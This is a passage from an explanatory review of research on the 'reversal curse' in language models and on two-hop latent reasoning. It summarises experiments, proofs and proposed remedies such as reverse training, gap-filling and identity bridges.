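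The researchers first noticed the pattern in real training text, where the passages with the most influence on the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington" mentioned the office before the man. They then tried invented facts, including "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Rewordings of this sentence had a strong influence as long as Pfaff's name came last. Sentences that began with his name had much less influence, and deleting the words about the presidency did not change it. The reversed sentences made the name "Zorald Pfaff" more likely in general, without connecting it to the office. The researchers got the same result with an invented substance called gleem, made of "hydrogenium and oxium".

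The effect also appears in translation. For a prompt that asked for an English-to-Mandarin translation, the most influential texts mostly had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages cut the influence of such texts at least tenfold. In their printed example, the drop is smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so little of the remaining influence came from the pairing. The method estimates the effect of a small change close to the model's final weights, and they acknowledge that a full training run might generalise across word orders in ways the method misses.

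In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch, so they knew what the training data contained. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving the person's name first and then six facts, such as date of birth, university and employer. To train the models on reverse questions, they included questions such as who was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, with answers, for half of the people. They then tested the models on the same kinds of question about the other half.

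The models scored close to zero on all ten kinds of reverse question, even when they were given all six facts and asked only for a first name. The result was the same with data on up to five million people and models five and a half times larger. The models had learnt the facts, since those trained on five varied biographies of each person answered more than 96 per cent of forward questions correctly. Reverse accuracy improved only when the biographies put some of the facts before the name, in which case the question no longer reversed the order of the text.

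Allen-Zhu and Li also report that GPT-4, given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, produced the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent of the time. This tests memory for a sequence more than knowledge of a fact. But they found that GPT-4 could retrieve the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. Each of these steps ran in a familiar direction.

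### Is the fact missing or out of reach?

Berglund and colleagues describe the curse partly as a failure of deduction. If A is identical to B, then B is identical to A, and a model that drew even the simplest conclusions from its training text would draw this one. GPT-3 can make this inference, since it did so nearly every time when the sentence was in its prompt. On this view, the problem is that training on a sentence does not lead the model to infer what follows from it. The team calls this account a simplification, because a language model predicts what people would write and so could have drawn the conclusion without stating it.

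Reversing a fact stated in the prompt is also fairly easy, because both names are there and the model mainly has to copy the right one. Small models can still fail, which *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* calls an "in-context reversal curse". In its 2025 experiments, GPT-2-style models read a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John" followed by a query in the other direction, and the test compared the probabilities they gave to the right name and a distractor. The problem seems to be less severe in larger models, so it does not explain the results for GPT-3.

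Berglund and colleagues' other account is statistical rather than logical. People often vary the order in which they mention things, so a text that contains "A is B" is more likely than most to also contain "B is A". A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B", even if it didn't understand identity. The comparison with random names tests for this increase, and GPT-3 showed no sign of it.

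Later experiments offered far more than thirty facts in both orders, which might be too few to teach the pattern. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented things, showing 19,800 in both directions and 200 in only one. A model trained in the ordinary way, by predicting the next token, still scored close to zero on the reverse of those 200. Together with the practice questions that Allen-Zhu and Li supplied, this result makes a shortage of examples an unlikely explanation. Either the models don't learn that facts can be reversed, or they learn it but can't apply it to a fact they have seen in only one direction.

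It is also possible that the weights hold the fact but the model can't retrieve it when given B. Lin, Fu and colleagues (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024) provide the most informative evidence. They fine-tuned six open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund's name-first and description-first facts, leaving out those that appeared in both orders. They then asked each question twice, once as an open question and once with four options. The table gives the range across the six models. Guessing would score 25 per cent on the multiple-choice questions.

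| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | The name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name, then description | The description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | The name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description, then name | The description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

(The open scores measure how many of the right words appear in the reply, so a few per cent means very little.)

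The second row supports the idea that the fact is stored but hard to retrieve. Models that almost never produced the name on their own picked it from four options about 70 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models understand that the name and the description are equivalent, and that the curse is probably a weakness in recalling facts backwards.

In the last row, models trained on description-first facts could say who composed "Abyssal Melodies" when asked openly, but did no better than chance when the right name was among the options. Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The sentence they wrote began with a name in 70 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. One model wrongly wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the piece, and chose him. A model that starts from "Uriah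 Hawthorne" has to recall the description from the name, which description-first training had not taught it to do. Measurements of attention in two Llama 2 models fit this explanation, as names contributed more to the answer than descriptions did in the middle and later layers. Training for twenty passes through the data instead of three did not help.

This habit of starting from names also undermines the conclusion about equivalence. When a reverse question lists four names, a model can answer it using facts in the forward direction, by recalling the description that goes with each name and choosing the one that fits. Similarly, if offered four countries including Andoria, a model could recall the capital of each and pick Andoria because its capital is Copperton. Without the options, it would have no country to start from. The models had not simply learnt which names and descriptions belong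 together, because they would then have done equally well on both groups of facts.

The best reading of these results is that the weights store the fact as a one-way link from A to B. The model learnt something it could use, but it lacks the reverse fact and isn't merely failing to express it. Only an open question shows whether a model can get from B to A.

### When "B is A" does not follow

The phrase "A is B" is a loose label for what these experiments tested. It doesn't follow from "a viper is a vertebrate" that a vertebrate is a viper. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names may test for "over-reversal", an inference the model should not make. A proper test has to use the inverse relation. If Andoria has Copperton as its capital, then Copperton is the capital of Andoria. If Michael is John's father,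 then John is Michael's child, though Michael may have other children.

The celebrity experiment largely meets this standard, because each description, such as the director of "A Journey Through Time", was meant to fit exactly one person. The result for real parents is more open to the objection, since a parent may have several children and only the famous one counted as a right answer. The ten tries were meant to allow for this. Some questions in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment also had several right answers, because people can share a date of birth, but the question that gave all six facts almost certainly had only one.

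Even where the reverse isn't certain, the original fact should usually make it more likely. Someone who hears that Daphne Barrington is a film director can't conclude that any given director is Barrington, but if asked to name a director, they should be a little more likely to name her than a person they have never heard described as one. GPT-3 showed no such increase, even for descriptions that fitted only one person. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose relations carefully and not to want a model that reverses everything, but it does not explain the scores.

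### Do people have a reversal curse?

People also find it harder to recall things backwards. Most of us are slower at reciting the alphabet from Z to A, and Berglund and colleagues cite many psychological experiments with similar results. In one from 1995, Li and Lewandowsky found that changing the visual and spatial layout of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two may rely on different processes. There is also evidence that other primates often fail to transfer what they have learnt in one temporal order to another.

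The resemblance is limited because reciting a list backwards means recovering a whole sequence, whereas naming the first woman in space requires only one link. Someone who has just learnt that it was Valentina Tereshkova can normally answer straight away. Berglund and colleagues found that models' performance falls from nearly perfect to nothing, and they know of no human effect as stark. Allen-Zhu and Li accept that some reverse searches, such as naming someone from a date of birth, are hard for people too. They therefore devised tasks with Chinese idioms and poems that they expect many secondary-school graduates in China to manage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly on them, but the human side of the comparison is an expectation rather than a measured score.

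*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) draws a different parallel with human memory. People often recognise an answer they could not have produced, and language models likewise do better on reverse questions when they can see the options. But the description-first models in Lin's experiment could produce a name when asked openly and failed to pick it out of a list of four. That would be very odd in a person, and it suggests that the similarity to human memory comes partly from how the test facts happened to be worded.

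### Models of 2025 and 2026

The curse also appears in a newer small model, Gemma-3 4B, which Google released openly in 2025. Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned it on new facts that included Berglund's celebrities, and with ordinary next-token training it scored close to zero in reverse. They got better results by changing what the model has to predict in training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) also found that models generally use facts in the prompt more flexibly than facts learnt by fine-tuning. But in some cases their fine-tuned models did manage reversals that were part of a larger structure of knowledge, which an isolated sentence about Andoria lacks.

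For the largest models, the best evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested thirteen models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things, such as the band Oasis and the club where it first played. A direct question asks for the one that comes second in the article, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. To separate facts a model lacks from facts it has but cannot recall, they looked at the facts it could complete when given the preceding text of the article. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of direct questions about these facts and 74 per cent of reverse ones. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from 9 points to 2. With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were easier than direct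 ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four.

Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions but find it harder to recall in one of them. That may be true of GPT-5 and well-known facts, since a large training set is likely to mention many of them in both orders. But multiple choice is weak evidence for it because, as Lin's results show, a model can work forwards from each option. Reasoning before the answer may help in a similar way, by letting the model think of candidates and check each in the direction it knows. Calderon and colleagues think it more likely that reasoning helps the model retrieve the fact itself. They found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model could complete from the article but not otherwise recall, and a much smaller share of the rest. But checking candidates would also work best for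 facts that the model has already learnt in the forward direction, so this finding fits both explanations.

The difference between GPT-4's 33 per cent and GPT-5's 74 per cent does not show that the curse has mostly gone, because the two tests used different facts and neither controlled what the model had read. Many of the parents in the older test are known only for having a famous child. No published experiment appears to have taught a frontier model new facts in one order and then tested it on them in the other, so nobody knows whether the most capable models of 2026 would do better than GPT-3 did with Daphne Barrington. In experiments that controlled the training text, with models up to the size of GPT-3, learning an isolated fact in one direction gave the model almost no ability to answer an open question in the other.

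## What causes the reversal curse, and do the remedies give the model one fact or two?

Let A stand for Andoria, B for Copperton and r for the relation "has as its capital". Training a model on "The capital of Andoria is Copperton" raises p(B | A, r), the probability of Copperton given Andoria and the relation. The reversed question, "Copperton is the capital of which country?", needs p(A | B, r⁻¹), where r⁻¹ is the inverse relation, "is the capital of". Bayes' rule connects the two:

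p(A | B, r⁻¹) = p(B | A, r) × p(A) / Σ p(B | A′, r) × p(A′), summed over every country A′.

Here p(A) is the probability of a country before anyone mentions a city. Suppose there are 200 equally likely countries, and the model gives Copperton a probability of 0.9 after Andoria and 0.001 after each of the others. The probability of Andoria given Copperton is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 199 × 0.001), or 82 per cent.

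A model trained only in the forward direction therefore already holds every number in the formula. But collecting them would mean running the model once for each of the 200 countries, and it normally starts its answer after a single pass of the prompt through its layers, which doesn't compute the sum. Training on this sentence does teach the model to predict "Andoria", but only from the words "The capital of", because "Copperton" comes later.

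### A model with two countries

A very simple model can be just a table of scores, with a column for each name that can appear in the prompt and a row for each possible answer. In this example, there are four names: the countries Andoria and Belmora, and their capitals, Copperton and Millbrook. To turn a column's scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. All scores start at zero, so each answer starts with a probability of 25 per cent.

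A training step on "Andoria, Copperton" changes only the Andoria column. With a step size of 1, the score for the right answer rises by one minus its probability, and the score for each wrong answer falls by its probability. After one step for each country, the table looks like this:

| Answer | Prompt: Andoria | Prompt: Belmora | Prompt: Copperton | Prompt: Millbrook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andoria | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
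| Belmora | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Copperton | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Millbrook | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom-left block, from countries to cities, now holds the right pattern. The model gives Copperton a 48 per cent probability after Andoria, and more training will bring this close to 100. Answering a reversed question requires the top-right block, from cities to countries, which is still zero. It will stay zero however long training lasts, because neither city ever appears in the prompt.

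Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that the same asymmetry arises in less artificial models. In one of them, names are random vectors that overlap slightly, and the training data contain both orders of every pair except one. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the missing reversal stays high. In a one-layer transformer, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never exceeds that of a random guess from the vocabulary. They also trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one, and the probability of the right answer in the missing order stayed the same or fell.

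In the single-layer proof, the model's prediction depends only on the name in the prompt, not on the relation. Such a model cannot learn a rule about inverse relations, so the practice pairs could not have helped. The 24-layer model doesn't have this restriction, so its failure is more informative.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analyse a case in which the zeros are less obvious. In a real transformer, the table is the product of two trained matrices, so an update for one name can change the scores for another. Their Theorem 3.3 shows that forward training still gives the right country no advantage over the wrong ones in a reversed question. The proof makes several assumptions:

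- The model has one layer, and its attention always gives equal weight to the name and the relation.
- Each name has an input vector that does not overlap with any other, and the vector for the reverse relation is exactly minus the vector for the forward one.
- The matrices are large enough to produce any table of scores.
- Training takes small steps, gets the loss below 1 at some point, and has a single best solution to move towards.

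For two countries, their solution gives each right capital a score of 7/12 and each wrong one −5/12. The columns for the cities are all zeros. The relation's own column adds 1/6 to each city's score and subtracts 1/6 from each country's. A reversed question flips those signs, so the two countries, Andoria and Belmora, score equally and higher than either city. The model has learnt that the answer is a country but can do no better than chance at picking which one, much like GPT-3 with the invented celebrities.

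### Weights or concepts?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found a case that doesn't fit the explanation these proofs suggest, that the curse results directly from training a model to predict the next word. They trained transformers on facts in which each thing was represented by its own learned vector instead of a name. The model chose an answer by comparing its prediction with all of these vectors. The training data gave facts about some things in both directions and facts about others in only one.

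Models with 1 to 18 layers learnt to supply the missing directions. Their mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer) was between 0.81 and 0.975, where 1 is perfect. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the test. Wang and Sun then gave each thing a two-word name and had ten things share each word, as people share first names and surnames. After ordinary next-word training on these names, models of every depth they tried answered 0.0 per cent of reversed questions correctly.

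Wang and Sun's explanation has two parts. The first is that a transformer represents a name it has read in its lower layers and a name it is about to write in its upper layers. If training does not link the two representations, what the model learns about Copperton as an answer does not carry over when it reads Copperton as a subject. They call this inconsistency and treat it as a case of the binding problem, the old question of how a brain or a network joins scattered information about one thing.

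They call the other part entanglement. Things with similar names activate some of the same units, so an update for one of them also moves the other. If the activations α produce the representation a, and β produces b, a training step with step size η changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b,

where L is the loss. The last term is interference. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so a moves two parts in its own direction and one part in the direction meant for b.

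To test the explanation, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the representation of the answer instead of its words, so a name has the same representation in both roles. This model could reverse facts, but it did worse as they added layers. When twenty things shared each word, accuracy in the deeper models fell almost to zero. Adding a memory layer that stores each name almost separately helped a lot, but not in a model with ordinary next-word training. These results support both parts of the explanation and suggest that inconsistency is the more basic problem. The design is hard to apply to ordinary text because the researchers had to tell the model where each name was and assume that no two names meant the same thing.

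In both accounts, forward training changes how the model responds to prompts containing Andoria but has almost no effect on prompts containing Copperton. They differ on how much of this follows from next-word prediction. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to that objective combined with weights that are free to become asymmetric. Wang and Sun show that a model trained with the same kind of objective can learn to reverse facts when each thing has one representation in both roles. Their result rules out a general law that next-word prediction always causes the curse, but it doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' theorems, which concern particular small models.

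However, a one-token name does not seem to be enough. Zhu's 24-layer model and the small models that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained from scratch all used single-token names, and all failed at reversal. Wang and Sun used more things, with at least 2,500 in the practice set, and trained for three million steps. Either difference might matter, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

### Training on reversed text

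If the objective treated both orders alike, a model trained on "John is tall" would also learn "tall is John", as Zhu and colleagues point out. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the usual objective and added a reversed copy of every text. With names kept whole, the Andoria sentence becomes "Copperton is Andoria of capital The". This is easy to distinguish from normal English, so the model treats it rather like a second language. Because Copperton now comes before Andoria, next-word training directly rewards predicting the country from the city.

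A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned on facts about invented celebrities. The table gives its accuracy on questions that reverse the order of the original sentences.

| Fine-tuning text | Trained name first, asked for the name | Trained description first, asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Original and reversed, names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
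| Original and reversed in random chunks of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

The method works only if the reversed text keeps the answer in its normal word order. Keeping names whole therefore helps when the answer is a name, but not when it is a long description. Only the version that keeps random chunks of text intact preserves long descriptions.

A test on invented biographies shows how narrow the new link can be. When given all six facts about a person, a model trained on reversed text that kept names intact produced the full name 99 per cent of the time, but the surname alone only 0.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on text reversed word by word scored 99.3 per cent on surnames and zero on full names. Golovneva and colleagues explain that a model often needs to write the earlier words of a name before it can retrieve the later ones. The training had linked the biography to a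 particular string of words, whereas someone who knows who a biography describes can give either the surname or the full name.

Reverse training doubles the number of tokens to train on. In a pretraining experiment with 1.4-billion-parameter models, the model trained with text reversed in random chunks averaged 48.8 per cent on nine standard benchmarks. A normal model averaged 47.5 per cent with the same original text and half the computation, and 49.4 per cent with the same computation and twice as much original text. Reversal is therefore a reasonable use of computation when text is scarce. The benefit for real facts was modest. Given a parent's name and asked for the celebrity child, the best reverse-trained model answered correctly within ten tries in 10.4 per cent of cases, compared with 3.9 per cent for the normal model with equal computation.

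### Hiding words and filling gaps

A masked language model learns by filling gaps using the words on both sides. Given "The capital of … is Copperton", it has to predict Andoria from Copperton, which is close to answering the reversed question. An ordinary left-to-right model can train on a similar task if each example is the sentence with gaps followed by the complete sentence. This makes the examples longer but doesn't require a different kind of model.

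Diffusion language models write by gap-filling. They start with a text made up entirely of gaps and fill them over several steps, in any order. Saying that gap-filling trains them in both directions does not fully explain why they suffer less from the reversal curse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out. In the training sentence, Copperton comes after the gap, but in "Copperton is the capital of …" it comes before, and practice with the first arrangement does not necessarily help with the second.

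The explanation proposed in the analysis is that the two arrangements share some of the model's weights. In a one-layer model, Copperton adds α × Y to the score for Andoria, where α is the share of the gap's attention that goes to Copperton and Y is how strongly the word "Copperton" favours the answer "Andoria". In many current models, word positions affect attention but not the information that attention retrieves, so Y is the same wherever Copperton appears. Learning to fill the gap in the training sentence raises Y, which can then help the model answer the reversed question.

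In the accompanying experiments, one-layer diffusion models trained on sequences of ten tokens answered 43 per cent of reversed questions, against 0 per cent for a comparable left-to-right model. As the theory predicts, this score fell to 11.5 per cent when the position encoding also affected the retrieved information, and rose to 99.8 per cent when it only added a distance penalty to attention. The proofs cover only one layer, and one relies on an idealised assumption about the statistics of attention. They also don't explain how a model learns which relations are inverses of each other.

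In this account, the model uses the same link from Copperton to Andoria in either word order. It stores the link from Andoria to Copperton as a separate entry in the same table of weights, which it learns when training hides Copperton. These entries correspond to the top-right and bottom-left blocks of the two-country model. Gap-filling trains both, so it can fix the reversal curse without making either depend on the other.

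A larger test had less favourable results. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, on statements of the form "A's parent is B", then on questions that ask for the parent. They compared this with their own remedy, which hides whole names and adds 200 reversed pairs and 200 exercises on inverse relations.

| Question | Right answer | Standard training | With the remedy |
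|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? (as in training) | B | 92.00% | 97.75% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.45% | 28.08% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.73% | 49.83% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.92% | 26.31% |

The model can reverse a good share of the facts, something left-to-right models trained in one order generally can't do. But rewording a question in the trained direction hurt performance as much as reversing it, so some of the failure comes from sensitivity to wording. The second stage of training also rewarded only answers that named the parent, which probably made the imbalance worse. He and colleagues describe their improvements as substantial, but in this comparison the reversed questions gained at most about three points.

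### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues wanted a remedy that used neither reversed text nor a new training objective. They added sentences that map each thing to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they called an identity bridge. These sentences are true of everyone and contain no information about who is married to whom.

They can still help because gradient descent is biased towards some of the many tables that fit the training data. In the setting of Theorem 3.3, it moves towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The nuclear norm tends to be small when a few repeated patterns can produce the whole table. A simplified version has one number for each block of the two-country model and leaves out the relation.

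| Training data | Country to country | Country to city | City to city | Norm if city to country is 0 | Norm if city to country is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Facts and identity bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 2 |

With facts alone, the simplest solution leaves the reverse block empty. The identity bridge forces the two diagonal blocks to be positive, and then it is simpler to fill the reverse block too, because a single pattern can produce four equal numbers. Theorem 3.4 proves that the right answer to every reversed question then scores highest. In this small model, the forward and reverse links have a common source.

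In practice, the simple bridge, "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. They had to rewrite the bridge as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each original fact six times. Accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" then rose from zero to about 50 per cent, and the same approach worked about as well for parents and children.

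The rewritten sentence adds no information in the logical sense, but it adds supervision by training the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, using a description of the man the test will ask about. It also allows a shortcut, in which the model copies the name that follows "wife of" and answers that Bob's wife is Bob. The model learnt this shortcut within a few steps and never lost it completely.

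The result also depended on the names and the training settings. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were one-token numbers but about 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. It ranged from 12 to 55 per cent depending on the strength of weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. The extra text is easy to provide, but the method is not yet reliable enough to add facts to a model.

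### Two entries for one fact

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models that had overcome the reversal curse to see whether they stored one fact or two. They compared a masked language model with a left-to-right model trained on sentences with gaps. For the simplest facts, which consisted of abstract symbols, they trained both models from scratch. For the others, they used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, as the masked model and Gemma-3 4B as the left-to-right model. As in their tests of next-token training, the training data contained the test facts in only one direction.

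| Facts | Masked language model | Left-to-right model with gaps | Either model, source never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last and most important column, the researchers never hid the source, which is the answer to a reversed question. In the Andoria sentence, they might hide "Copperton" or the words for the relation, but not "Andoria". The models still received the whole fact, and the masked model could use words on both sides of a gap, yet neither could reverse a single test fact. The model therefore has to be trained to produce the answer, not just given text in both directions.

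In a related experiment on the forward direction, a masked model that always saw B during training but never had to predict it scored 0 per cent when asked to complete "A is related to …". Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that this matters for chat models, because developers often train them to predict only the answers in a conversation. A name that appears only in the questions may then influence the model's replies without the model learning to produce it.

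The models that overcame the reversal curse had learnt more than an association between two words. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they did not complete "glon are more dangerous than …" with "femp", so their answers followed the direction of the relation. They also transferred something from one sentence form to another, since they had been trained to fill the gap before "glon" but were tested on a question that put "glon" first. They may have learnt to do this from training on other facts in both forms. The researchers concede that it is reasonable to call this generalisation in behaviour.

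To study how the facts are stored, they compared the model's hidden activations at the point where it gives its answer. In the Andoria example, this would mean comparing the activations for the question about Andoria's capital with those for the question about Copperton's country. If both questions drew on one stored fact, their activations might be more alike than those for unrelated facts. Across 20 facts, the forward and reverse activations were far apart in both kinds of model. In the masked model, a fact's reverse looked about as distant as an unrelated fact.

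This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one recording comes just before the model produces "Copperton" and the other just before it produces "Andoria". The recordings would probably differ even if both answers came from a shared record in an earlier layer.

The linear probe tests for a more subtle connection: whether there is a standard step from any fact to its reverse, which the model could reuse for new facts. In some models, for example, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the recording for each reversed fact from the recording for the original. They did the same for pairs of facts that were not reversals of each other, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

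In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts. In the masked model, the classifier mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that both models store the forward and reverse directions as separate entries. They also infer from the classifier results that the masked model groups facts by subject more strongly than the left-to-right model does, but the distances had suggested the opposite, so this point is unsettled.

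Coda-Forno and colleagues note that a linear probe would miss a nonlinear link between the two directions. They also did not test whether changing one entry changed the other. Their most secure finding is therefore the behavioural one, that reversal disappeared completely when the source was never a prediction target. The internal evidence can plausibly be read as showing two entries, which fits the theory of diffusion models, in which the two directions have different weights.

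### Is a cured model's picture of the world better?

Learning to use a fact in both directions does refine a model's "world model" in the behavioural sense. A model that can name the country from the capital as well as the capital from the country gives more consistent answers, which can help in longer chains of reasoning. Wang and Sun trained their specially designed model on linked sums such as "X plus Y equals Z", where it has to work out a value and attach it to the right name before continuing. It did better than OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, on problems with about 400 to 6,500 facts. The comparison is uneven, because the specially designed model had trained for this kind of problem and held the facts in its weights, while the general models had them in the prompt. But standard transformers that also held the facts in their weights failed.

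Training on reversed text or gap-filling rewards the model for producing Andoria from Copperton, so a model that then passes the reversal test may only have learnt a second link, without forming a more unified internal picture. There is a stronger case that the identity bridge and Wang and Sun's design join the two directions, but the evidence comes from a proof about a one-layer model and from a model designed for this problem.

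The difference would matter most when a fact changes. Suppose Andoria moves its capital from Copperton to Millbrook, and a cured model trains on "The capital of Andoria is Millbrook" with gaps in every position. It would learn to produce Millbrook when given Andoria, and Andoria when given Millbrook. If it stores these as separate links, training on that sentence would not weaken the old link from Copperton to Andoria, and the model might still name Andoria as the country whose capital is Copperton.

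## Can a model combine a new fact with others it knows?

"What is the capital of the country that Ilsa Marn leads?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts, that Ilsa Marn is the president of Andoria and that Andoria's capital is Copperton. Andoria is called the bridge entity because it connects the two facts, though the question doesn't name it. Language models often know both facts and still get such questions wrong if they have to answer immediately.

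A chain of thought removes most of the difficulty because it puts the name Andoria into the context, where the model can process it from the lowest layer up. If the model has to give the answer as its first word, it must do both look-ups in a single pass through the layers. The middle layers must produce a hidden state that represents Andoria, and the layers above must then get from that state to Copperton. If only the lower layers store the fact about the capital, the model can't use it for the second look-up, because the pass has already gone beyond those layers.

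A model may answer a question about real facts correctly without combining them, a problem that invented facts avoid. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because it has often seen her name near those words, or because that is a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

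### The two-hop curse

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran the experiment that gave the "two-hop curse" its name. They made up 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, both with and without written steps, to give the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243, the models were trained only on the separate facts and then tested on the two-hop questions. With thirty wordings of each fact and question, the dataset contained 68,580 questions and answers.

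The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this material. All four learnt the single facts and answered the new two-hop questions reasonably well when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, all four scored at chance. In the two open models, where the researchers could measure probabilities, the right city was no more likely than a city taken at random from another test question, so counting correct answers had not missed a small improvement.

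One possible cause is the order of the layers. If training stored the fact about the marriage in a higher layer than the fact about the birthplace, the model could not use them in sequence in a single pass. But as Balesni and colleagues point out, chance should put about half of the pairs in the right order, and the models scored far below 50 per cent. They also forced the right order in Llama by training only its lower layers on the marriages and only its middle layers on the birthplaces, but this did not help. An extra training signal that pushed the hidden state at the end of "Russ's spouse" towards the name Hay did not help either. The model learnt to produce the right state for the training questions but not for new ones.

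Llama did score above chance at combining two facts when they always appeared together in one training document. It also did so when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated chains. The shared-document result is weaker evidence of composition than it looks, because ordinary training on a document containing both "Russ" and "Showing" makes the second name more likely after the first. The model may then answer "Showing" without using Hay as the intermediate step.

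The more telling success came when only one of the two facts was new. The researchers taught Llama facts linking invented people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about the real thing without naming it, for example what year her favourite language came out. Across 17 sets of about 20 facts each, the model recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and knew roughly 65 per cent of the old ones. It answered roughly 20 per cent of these two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence that language models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate step, which seems right, since no text could have linked Hassan-Virtanen to a release year. But the model still failed on more than two thirds of the questions for which it knew both facts.

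The researchers tentatively suggest that the problem is how the model represents the bridge entity, the one that links the two facts. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an answer, but to find Hay's birthplace it must use Hay as a starting point, and a hidden state that suits one purpose may not suit the other. This is close to Wang and Sun's explanation of the reversal curse, in which a model represents a name differently when reading it than when about to write it. The suggestion does not explain why combining old and new facts works better than combining two new ones, a result that the researchers say surprised them.

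### An answer to say, or a thing to reason about

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), a single-author preprint from November, develops this suggestion into a detailed account of changes to facts about things the model has already learned about. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the fact that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, and is then asked who her country's head of state is. The new fact supplies Japan, the bridge between the person and the answer, and the model had already learned who Japan's head of state is.

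Shi tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 213 two-hop questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark of altered facts. After plain fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time but answered only 30 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. Before fine-tuning, they had correctly answered slightly more than half of the same questions using the original facts, so they could combine facts of this type. In 25 to 56 per cent of their errors, the fine-tuned models gave the bridge as the answer, for instance "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

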